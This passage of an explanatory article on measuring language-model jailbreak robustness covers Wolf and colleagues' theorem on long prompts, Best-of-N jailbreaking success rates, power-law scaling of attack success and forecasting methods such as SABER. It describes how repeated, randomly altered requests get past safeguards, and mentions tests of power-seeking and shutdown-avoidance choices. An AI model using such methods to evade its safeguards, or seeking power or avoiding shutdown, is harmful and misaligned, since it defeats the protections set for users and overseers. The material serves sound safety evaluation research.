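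This answers the complaint that red teams work in different ways, but exploration can't support a claim that one model is safer than another or that a model is safe enough to release. The complaint about disclosure also remains unanswered. Microsoft told the Spanish newspaper El País (*Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso*, 2026) that its red team can block a product until the company has fixed serious risks, but would not say whether the team had ever done so. CSO Online reports that President Trump revoked Biden's order and left standards largely to industry, so outsiders may have to wait some time for common rules.

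### What a long enough prompt can do

Repeating a request leaves its odds unchanged, but adding text to it may shift them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions there is no limit to the shift. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

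P is the probability that the unprompted model gives to a text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities of that text under the bad and good sources, and α is the weight of the bad source. The paper also assumes that every sentence has a score, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Sentences from the bad source score at most γ on average, where γ is below zero.

A prompt s changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

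new odds of the bad source = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Text more typical of the bad source raises the odds that the model will continue in the same manner. The main assumption, which Wolf and colleagues call distinguishability, is that each further sentence drawn from the bad source raises the natural logarithm of these odds by more than some fixed amount β on average, however much text came before. The odds then grow without limit as the prompt gets longer, so for any small number ε, some prompt brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

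Suppose α is 0.001 and β is 0.5. On average, the probability of the bad source reaches 50% after about 14 sentences and 99% after about 23. If the developer cuts α a thousandfold, to one in a million, reaching 50% takes about 28 sentences. In this model, the cut adds only about 14 sentences, whereas an attacker who only repeats a request needs roughly a thousand times as many attempts after a thousandfold cut in the chance of success.

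Wolf and colleagues extend the result to other safeguards. With an added assumption about how much the effect of each sentence can vary, they prove that standing instructions placed before the user's text give only limited protection, and that a user can produce the same shift through a conversation of short messages. Choosing the best of several replies gives no guarantee either. Anthropic's rejection sampling, for example, had to show two of the 16 replies, so if a prompt made nearly all of them harmful, the best two would probably be harmful too.

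The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour with a "finite probability", but a nonzero probability is not enough. If a model produced a harmful sentence once in a thousand sentences, purely at random and whatever the earlier text, no prompt could make that sentence more likely. The theorem's assumptions exclude such a model. Real models do respond to context, so what matters is whether the effect persists for a particular behaviour in a particular model. Wolf and colleagues measured possible values of β in models of the LLaMA family, and found that prompts built by the method in their proof did produce bad behaviour. This supports the assumption for the behaviours and models they tried, but not for every request that a commercial model refuses.

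They also saw preliminary signs that RLHF makes the bad source easier to distinguish from the good one. In the example above, a developer who cut α to one in a million but doubled β to 1 would be back at 14 sentences. But a developer could lower β by training a model to give little weight to the style of a user's text when it chooses its own.

In DeepMind's tests of whole conversations, Perez and colleagues found that the share of offensive replies tended to rise as an adversarial conversation went on, and that a reply was more likely to be offensive if all the earlier ones had been. Earlier replies may have influenced later ones, as the theory predicts. But some conversations may have been about worse subjects from the start, which would produce the same correlation.

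A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so the theorem doesn't help an attacker if the required prompt exceeds that limit. Bad behaviour in the theorem's sense also doesn't have to be competent. A prompt may get a model to explain how to build a weapon, but the instructions will be wrong if the model lacks the knowledge.

Above all, the theorem doesn't address the resources an attack requires or the chance of detection. The proof constructs a prompt, but it doesn't estimate what it would take to find one that works against a commercial service whose internals the attacker can't see. It also covers only the model, without the filters and account monitoring around it. An output filter can return nothing if all the model's possible replies are bad. An input filter may even benefit from the effect the theorem describes. The prompt works because its text is far more typical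 of bad behaviour than of good, and a classifier can look for that difference. An attacker may still find text that changes the model's behaviour without triggering the filter, but that is a harder problem than the one Wolf and colleagues solved.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the result, without its assumptions, as a reason to expect that no model will ever be completely safe. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the result, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. The spammer in Dalvi's 2004 game left a blocked message alone under the same condition. Some testers now similarly express a safeguard's strength as the time or money an attacker needs to get past it.

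## Why success keeps rising with more attempts

Testers need to know how many attempts an attack takes to express a safeguard's strength as the time or money an attacker needs. Hughes, Price and colleagues measured this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), with up to 10,000 attempts on each harmful request. Their attack makes random surface changes to a request while keeping it readable, and tries new ones until a response counts as harmful or the attempts run out. It doesn't use earlier responses to choose the changes, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

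### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

The experimenters used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They left out the copyright requests, the kind Larsen found so unstable. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people reviewed every one it flagged. A response counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete.

| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
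|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 12% | 8% |
| 100 | 41% | 66% | 49% | 64% | 18% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 85% | 74% | 85% | 42% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 92% | 89% | 95% | 64% | 50% |

When the experimenters made each request once in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of 159 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. For the table, they recorded one long series of attempts per request, reshuffled it 100 times and averaged the results, rather than running the attack separately for each row.

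All six models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores can't be used to rate a current service. Hughes and colleagues had also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as they expected a real attacker would. The trend is of more lasting interest than the scores, because success rates in every column are still rising at 10,000 attempts, but more and more slowly. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts succeeded on 41% of the requests, and the next 9,900 added 37 percentage points.

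The same thing happened with images and speech. With up to 7,200 attempts, the share of requests drawn as images that succeeded ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. For spoken requests, it ranged from 59% to 87% across four models. Images worked less well than text on the same model, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was easier to attack through speech than through text.

Two defended models took more attempts to break. Circuit breaking, a training method meant to interrupt a model as it starts to produce harmful text, lowered the attack's success rate on a small Llama model to 52%, compared with 94% on a similar model without it. The attack succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet, a commercial model that adds undisclosed defences to circuit breaking. That figure rose to 67% after the experimenters tailored their attack to Cygnet, so the 5% had depended heavily on which attack they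 used.

### New wordings and repeats of the same wording

Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1 to separate the effect of new wordings from the randomness of the model's sampling. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered versions succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the share for 500 plain repeats. The altered versions also did better on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by a factor of 3.5 on one model and 22 on the other. At temperature zero, plain repeats barely raised the success rate after the first try on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

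They also ran the full attack at temperature zero, so nearly all the variation came from the altered wordings. The attack's success fell less than might be expected. For text, the final success rate dropped by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by amounts in between on the other models.

A simple example shows why new wordings can help so much. Suppose a model always refuses nine in ten wordings of a request and answers the remaining one half of the time. A randomly chosen wording then has a 5% chance of working on the first attempt, whether the attacker goes on to repeat it or change it. An attacker who sends the same randomly chosen wording 100 times has about a 10% chance of ever succeeding, because nine in ten wordings never work. An attacker who picks a new wording at random each time has a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, chance of succeeding at least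 once.

The experiment doesn't show that variety is the whole explanation. It compared altered wordings with the plain request, so the altered wordings may also be more likely to work on average. Repeating the plain request can also help, as Nguyen's test of Llama 2 showed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) points out that nobody had mapped how new wordings and repeated responses combine across the full range of both.

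Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each another 100 times. At temperature 1, these prompts worked again in 15% of tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the other text models in between. The average over the six models is 29%, though the paper gives 20%, 30% and 32% in different places. At temperature zero, most prompts either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time, and the average was only slightly higher. The researchers also looked for features that distinguished the successful changes and found no significant ones. They concluded that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliable ways to get past the safeguards.

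That conclusion is fair for a user who wants one dependable prompt, but the successful wordings were probably better than a typical variation. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 47% of the successes took more than 100 attempts, which suggests that each new variation of those requests had around a 1% chance of working, or less. If the successful prompts for those requests were no better than that, the other successful prompts would have to work again almost 90% of the time to bring the average repeat rate up to 46%. Requests that easy would nearly all have succeeded within the first few attempts. More likely, wordings differ widely in how often they work, and the attack tends to stop on one of the better ones.

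### A straight line on logarithmic axes

When Hughes and colleagues plotted the negative logarithm of the ASR against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic, the points for most models fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

N is the number of attempts per request, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is 0.69 when attempts have succeeded on half of the requests and 0 when they have succeeded on all of them. The constant a sets how well the model resists the first attempt, and b sets how fast its resistance falls as N grows.

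*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports fitted values for the text attacks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a = 3.44 and b = 0.31. With these values, the formula predicts success rates of 44%, 67% and 82% after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, slightly above the measured 41%, 63% and 78%. Across the six models in the table, b ranges from 0.26 to 0.49 and a from 2.6 to 6.3.

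With b = 0.31, ten times as many attempts multiply −log(ASR) by 10^(−0.31), or about 0.49. Halving the logarithm of a number amounts to taking the number's square root. So for this model, each tenfold increase in attempts takes the success rate to roughly its square root, from 41% to 64% and then to 80%.

Because the pattern is so regular, Hughes and colleagues tried to use small tests to predict how often larger attacks would succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) approaches the same problem by treating each attempt as a trial with an unknown chance of success. Hughes and colleagues also suggested that the attack might eventually succeed on any request. The formula can't be evidence for that, because for any positive a and b it approaches 100% as N grows, so it can't represent a request on which the attack never succeeds.

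### Why the average falls so slowly

The power law looks odd beside the formula for a single request, in which N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Once it is small, it almost equals −log(ASR) for that request, since −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small. At p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, a drop by a factor of more than 8,000. Under the power law for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making ten times as many attempts only halves −log(ASR).

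Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain how an average of exponential curves can follow a power law. Six of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, and the team reused its data. Brown and colleagues had also found this kind of curve outside jailbreaking in 2024, when they let language models make up to 10,000 attempts at mathematical problems.

The success rate keeps rising with more attempts because requests vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a test set has three equal groups of requests, with success probabilities per attempt of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table gives the share of each group that has succeeded at least once after N attempts, and the average across the whole set.

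| Attempts (N) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | ASR of the whole set | −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 3.30 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 1.38 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 0.13 |

Each group goes from mostly resisting to mostly broken over roughly a hundredfold range of attempts, but these ranges start at different points, so the average keeps climbing. In the first ten attempts, nearly all the gains come from the easy group. By 100 attempts, the easy group adds nothing more, and most of the rise comes from the middle group. After 1,000 attempts, almost every request that still resists is in the hardest group, so only that group can raise the average further.

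From 1 to 10 attempts, −log(ASR) falls to 42% of its value, and from 10 to 100 it falls to 40% of its new value. A power law produces a steady ratio for each tenfold step, and this one would have an exponent of about 0.39, close to the 0.395 that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o. But from 100 to 1,000 attempts the figure falls to 24% of its value, and by 10,000 attempts practically every request has succeeded, because there is no fourth group of harder requests. A fourth group at 0.0001 and a fifth at 0.00001 would keep the line nearly straight for longer.

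In this example, applying the single-request formula to the average p, 0.037, overestimates how quickly success rises. The formula predicts success on half of the requests after 19 attempts and on 98% after 100. Reaching half actually takes 59 attempts, and 58% of requests have succeeded after 100.

### Which mixture of requests gives a power law

Real requests don't come in three neat groups. Schaeffer and colleagues describe their difficulty with a probability density f(p), which gives the relative number of requests at each value of p. The share of requests still holding out after N attempts is the single-request failure probability averaged over this density:

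1 − ASR = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

For small p, the chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is close to e^(−Np). This is nearly 1 when p is far below 1/N and nearly 0 when p is far above it. So the requests that still have not succeeded after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and as N grows, their share depends only on the density of p very close to zero.

Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Substituting u = Np gives

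∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−Np) dp = C·N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

The last integral equals Γ(b), the gamma function at b, which doesn't depend on N. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly all requests, 1 − ASR and −log(ASR) are almost equal, so −log(ASR) also falls as N^(−b), with the same b as in the density.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If −log(ASR) follows a power law with exponent b for large N, then the density of p near zero must behave like p^(b−1), provided it is reasonably smooth there and no share of the requests has p = 0. If some requests could never succeed, the success rate would level off below 100% and the power law would end.

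When every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the density is flat, b is 1, and the share of requests still unsuccessful after N attempts is exactly 1/(N + 1). Ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many unsuccessful requests. With b = 0.31, as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, and the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^0.31. So among the requests with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, about half also have less than a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and about a quarter have less than a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance. Making ten times as many attempts therefore succeeds on only about half of the remaining requests.

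To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each request separately and found that −log(ASR) fell exponentially. They also estimated p for every request and, for most models, found many values near zero, as expected. They calculated b in two ways, from the spread of p and from the slope of the average curve. The two results agreed closely for the mathematical problems and less closely for the jailbreaks.

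They suspect that the poorer match comes from how the jailbreak data were collected. Hughes's team stopped working on a request once an attempt succeeded, and sent attempts in batches of 60, so they admit that "independent attempts" was not a fully correct description. They regard this as a minor correction, but it weakens the check on single requests. A request whose first success came on attempt 800 provides only one waiting time, from which p can be estimated as roughly 1 in 800. A curve calculated from that estimate will be exponential whether or not the real chance of success stayed constant across attempts. The mathematical problems are better evidence, because Brown and colleagues made all 10,000 attempts at each one.

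The theorems also describe the limit where the attack success rate (ASR) is close to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was at 50% after 10,000 attempts. At that rate, 1 − ASR is 0.50 and −log(ASR) is 0.69, so the step that treats them as equal is still rough. But the explanation that a wide spread of difficulty slows the average down doesn't depend on that step. It is less certain whether the curve is exactly a power law, and *Escaping Alignment* denies that it is.

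The mathematics doesn't explain why the requests are spread out in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. The first is that people who build a test set try to include a range of difficulty, so that the test is neither trivial nor hopeless. The second is that researchers are more likely to take an interest in results that form a striking pattern. If the first is right, the exponent b depends partly on who chose the requests, and the same model could have a different b on another test set.

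The jailbreak data show that requests vary very widely in difficulty. According to Hughes and colleagues, the number of attempts before success was spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so roughly as many requests took 10 to 100 attempts as took 100 to 1,000. Mostly the same requests were hard for different models. Rankings of the requests by attempts needed had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. The model with circuit breaking had lower correlations with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5, which may mean that it protects against different things.

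### A model without hard requests

For one model in the data, the small open-weight Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall in the average. Each request still followed its own exponential curve, as with the other models.

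If the hardest request in a set has a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt, the expected share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts is at most 0.99^N, which is almost zero after 1,000 attempts. Easier requests affect how the curve starts, but they can't prevent this decline. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed a case where p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale down to a fixed minimum, and the decline again became exponential in the end.

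The original study reports a success rate of 94% for the Llama model, not 100%. It also reports that human reviewers rejected some successes after the attack had already stopped on those requests, which artificially flattened the Llama 3 curve at high N. This may explain the difference between the two papers. If so, a few of the requests that Schaeffer and colleagues treat as broken may have been harder to break than they looked.

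Any finite test set must eventually behave like this one. Among 159 requests, one has the lowest chance of success per attempt, p. If p is above zero, the curve will turn exponential once the number of attempts, N, is well past 1/p. A power law can therefore describe the curve only while a reasonable number of hard requests have yet to succeed. For a robust model, that may remain the case far beyond 10,000 attempts.

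### What a single-attempt score leaves out

Suppose three models all score 3.7% when a tester sends each request once. The first has the three groups of requests described above. The second has p = 0.037 for every request. The third always gives harmful answers to the same 3.7% of requests and never to the rest. After 1,000 attempts per request, the first model has given harmful answers to 88% of the requests, the second to practically all of them, and the third still to 3.7%. A single-attempt score therefore doesn't show how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

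The single-attempt score can also improve sharply when a model is barely any safer against repeated attempts. Suppose the first model's developer makes the easy group ten times harder, cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01. The single-attempt score drops from 3.7% to 0.7%, but the success rate after 1,000 attempts stays at 88%, because 1,000 attempts are still almost certain to succeed at p = 0.01. If the developer instead makes the hardest group ten times harder, cutting p from 0.001 to 0.0001, the single-attempt score hardly moves, but the success rate after 1,000 attempts falls from 88% to 70%. The first change does help against casual users, who ask once or twice, so a developer may reasonably want both, but a test with one attempt per request would detect only the first.

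*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 attack on three newer open-weight models without added defences. Only 4% to 17% of single attempts succeeded, but within 100 attempts the attack succeeded at least once on 62% to 92% of the requests. The model with the 4% rate reached 62%. It would have reached about 99% if all its requests had been equally hard, so here too a group of hard requests lowered the average.

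The ranking of models or attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In the 2024 results, attacks succeeded on more requests with Claude 3 Opus than with GPT-4o-mini after 50 attempts (58% versus 54%), but on fewer after 10,000 (92% versus 95%). These differences are only a few requests and may be due to chance, but they are consistent with the fitted exponents, since GPT-4o-mini has the larger b. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed the number and arrangement of the attempts.

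Repeated attempts can also be combined with other methods. When Hughes and colleagues added a second jailbreak to their random changes, they matched their earlier 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about one twenty-eighth of the attempts. On its own, the second jailbreak had succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. A tester who tried it once per request would have judged it weak and missed how many attempts it could save someone prepared to keep trying.

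## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

Hughes's team tried each request up to 10,000 times to see how far success rates would rise. Few testers can do that for every model and attack, and even 10,000 attempts are few compared with a popular service's traffic. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* explains that a test may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries every day. If one query in 100,000 gets a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding nothing, but a service that receives a million such queries a day would give about ten harmful answers in that time.

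Two methods try to predict such failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider one harm at a time and predict how dangerous the worst wording will be once people have tried a great many, which depends on the highest values of p. SABER, proposed in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, covers a whole set of harmful requests and predicts what share will still have failed after many attempts at each, which depends on the lowest values of p.

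### From the highest scores in a test to the worst query after release

Jones and colleagues call p the elicitation probability when the query is one exact text. It is the share of responses that would be harmful if someone sent that text over and over. Two queries can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a billion and one in a thousand, and still look equally safe in a test with one response each.

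The researchers convert each p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. A higher p gives a higher score. Scores can take any value, so extending a trend in the scores never leads to a probability below 0 or above 1.

The method assumes that the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries.

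| Queries | Highest p | −log p | Score | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.82 | −2.63 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.14 | −1.81 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.09 | −1.41 | forecast |

The score rises by 0.41 at each step, which multiplies −log p by two thirds, so −log p follows a power law in the number of queries. Hughes's power law described the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, whereas this one describes the single most dangerous query.

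In practice the method needs only one test set. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit the line

log(share of queries that score above s) = a·s + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach a higher score. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should reach. With a test of 1,000 queries, the ten points cover a single tenfold range, and a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line across two more.

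The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distributions. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel family, produces exactly this straight line. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction errors shrink during training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and if the tail belongs to another family, the line will bend. A straight line also has no ceiling, so extending it implies that with enough queries some wording will work almost every time, though there may be no such wording for a well-protected harm.

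The researchers use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries. In the example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a p above some threshold. If the line in the example holds, about one query in 2.6 million has a p above 10%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

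For the 100,000 queries in the example, the aggregate risk is roughly 10%, several times the worst-query risk, because many queries with a lower p each add a little. A service can therefore be quite likely to give a harmful answer even though no single query is likely to get one. Aggregate risk matters most when a single leak does the damage, while behaviour frequency is a better measure of the danger of a prompt that people can copy and reuse.

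### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers divided these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for use after release. They forecast the highest p in each large set from a small one and compared the forecast with the measured value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

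Measuring a p of one in a billion by sampling would take billions of responses. The researchers instead wrote one short harmful sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, and calculating it takes a single pass through the model. But a model can phrase the same information in many other ways, so the calculation understates the real chance of a harmful answer.

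For comparison, they also tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set. Its forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 2.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so they typically missed by a factor of about 250. The line through the ten highest scores had an average error of 1.7, or a factor of about 50. It came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. In absolute terms, the misses averaged under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

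Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the line's average error by 0.68, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the line's predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence. The line-based method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, but the right benchmark may be higher. The line-based method forecasts the level of p that one query in n reaches. The highest p among n random queries exceeds that level about 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of the level would underestimate the maximum that often. Against that benchmark, the line-based method errs on the side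 of caution by more than Jones and colleagues suggest.

The line had a bigger advantage in forecasts of behaviour frequency, for which the researchers measured the probability of one key word in the harmful sentence, given the words before it. Its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 6), against 3.7 (a factor of about 4,500) for the log-normal method. For aggregate risk, the line's forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, against 2.5.

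These results all concern a fixed sentence or word, but a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to a real jailbreak test. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query and counted those that contained a key word from the correct instructions. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the highest p in the test would remain the highest in the larger set. When the highest p was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted the change 75% of the time.

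The smaller error doesn't mean that forecasts of real answers are easier. Sampling a few hundred responses can detect only fairly large probabilities, and a probability that is already 20% can't rise by more than a factor of five. An answer can also contain a key word and still be useless to an attacker.

The method also applies to behavior other than jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do with real tools.

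Anthropic researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether a red team should generate a few attack queries with an expensive model or many with a cheap one. Anthropic reports that the forecasts picked the better option 79% of the time in settings where the true results differed by a factor of more than 100. Across all 223 settings, they picked it 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often.

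### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

The forecasts need a value of p for each query, and estimating a small p by ordinary sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The method alters the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. It then samples from the unsafe version and weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes an answer with probability 1 in 10 and the original with probability 1 in 100,000, the answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer.

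In tests on five small open-weight models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests that precise estimates of single probabilities could be inputs to Jones's forecasts.

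Angell and colleagues then made their own forecasts. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, estimated p for all 7,725 versions, and used a random 30% to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easier than Jones's because the set they predicted was only 2.3 times the size of the set they predicted from, and the random split left versions of almost every request in both.

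### Forecasting how many requests will hold out

Feng and colleagues developed SABER, which predicts ASR@N for a large N from a much smaller number of attempts. They assign a p to each harmful request, rather than to each exact wording as Jones does. This p covers drawing a wording, getting a response and having a judge rule on it.

Estimating p for each request from a small test and putting it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives unreliable forecasts for hard requests. A request with p = 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. The tester would then estimate its p as zero and predict that it will never succeed, though 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

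Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how p varies across the whole set of requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The positive constants α and β set the shape of the distribution, and B(α, β) makes the total probability equal to 1. A small α means many requests have a p very close to zero. The software chooses the α and β that best fit the number of successes on each request. It then counts a request with no successes as evidence that some requests are hard, but doesn't assume that the request's p is zero.

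Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. This is the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues explained, with α in place of b.

The version of SABER that usually worked best, which Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator, removes C by starting from a success rate that the tester has already measured after n attempts:

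ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose that α is 0.3 and that, with n = 100 attempts per request, at least one attempt succeeds for 20% of the requests. At N = 10,000, n/N is 0.01, and 0.01^0.3 is about 0.25. The share of requests without a success therefore falls from 80% to about a quarter of that, or 20%, which makes the forecast ASR about 80%. At N = 1,000, the forecast is about 60%. The obvious method would give 20% at both points, because it estimates p as zero for every request without a success in the test.

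The anchored estimator is an approximation, most accurate when β is small compared with n. In this example β would have to be about 90, and the exact Beta formula gives 76% at N = 10,000. In Feng's experiments the fitted β never exceeded about 16, so the approximation caused less error there.

### Testing SABER's forecasts

Feng and colleagues used the same 159 HarmBench requests as Hughes's team. They tried three attacks on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and used two automated judges to score the responses, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from a sample of 100 of those attempts per request.

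SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the obvious method. Half of the combinations were easy cases, with true rates above 97%, but SABER also did much better than the obvious method where there was more room for error. When the true rate was 75.2%, for example, SABER predicted 74.3% and the obvious method predicted 63.4%. SABER's worst prediction was 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%. Most of its errors were underestimates, so unlike Jones's method, it tends to make a model look somewhat safer than it is.

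The experiment extrapolates only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000. The worked example extrapolates a hundredfold, so it depends more heavily on α and on the shape of the distribution near zero. The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that success rates follow a fixed power law.

Two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini show why the spread of p matters. One used a model trained to write text that gets past refusals, and the other used random surface changes like those in Hughes's study. The trained attack succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it after 15 attempts per request. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attack on 75%.

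The fitted distributions explain the reversal. The trained attack had an α of 0.16 and a β of 0.44, which gives an average p of about 27%, while the random changes had an α of 0.37 and a β of 2.14, which gives about 15%. But the trained attack worked very well on some requests and almost never on many others, so extra attempts added less than they did with the random changes.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. For targets that take many more attempts to reach, the estimate is extremely sensitive to α. In the worked example, reaching 95% would take about a million attempts per request with α = 0.3, but about 105 million with α = 0.2. The same change in α lowers the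 forecast ASR at 10,000 attempts only from 80% to 68%.

A tester with a limited number of attempts has to choose between testing more requests and repeating each one more often. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of α by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. An earlier paper, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), also uses a Beta distribution. Its method concentrates attempts on the items that have proved hardest. In simulations, this did much better than dividing attempts equally when a set had many easy items and a few very hard ones, though the benefit was difficult to isolate in real data.

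### What has to stay the same after the test

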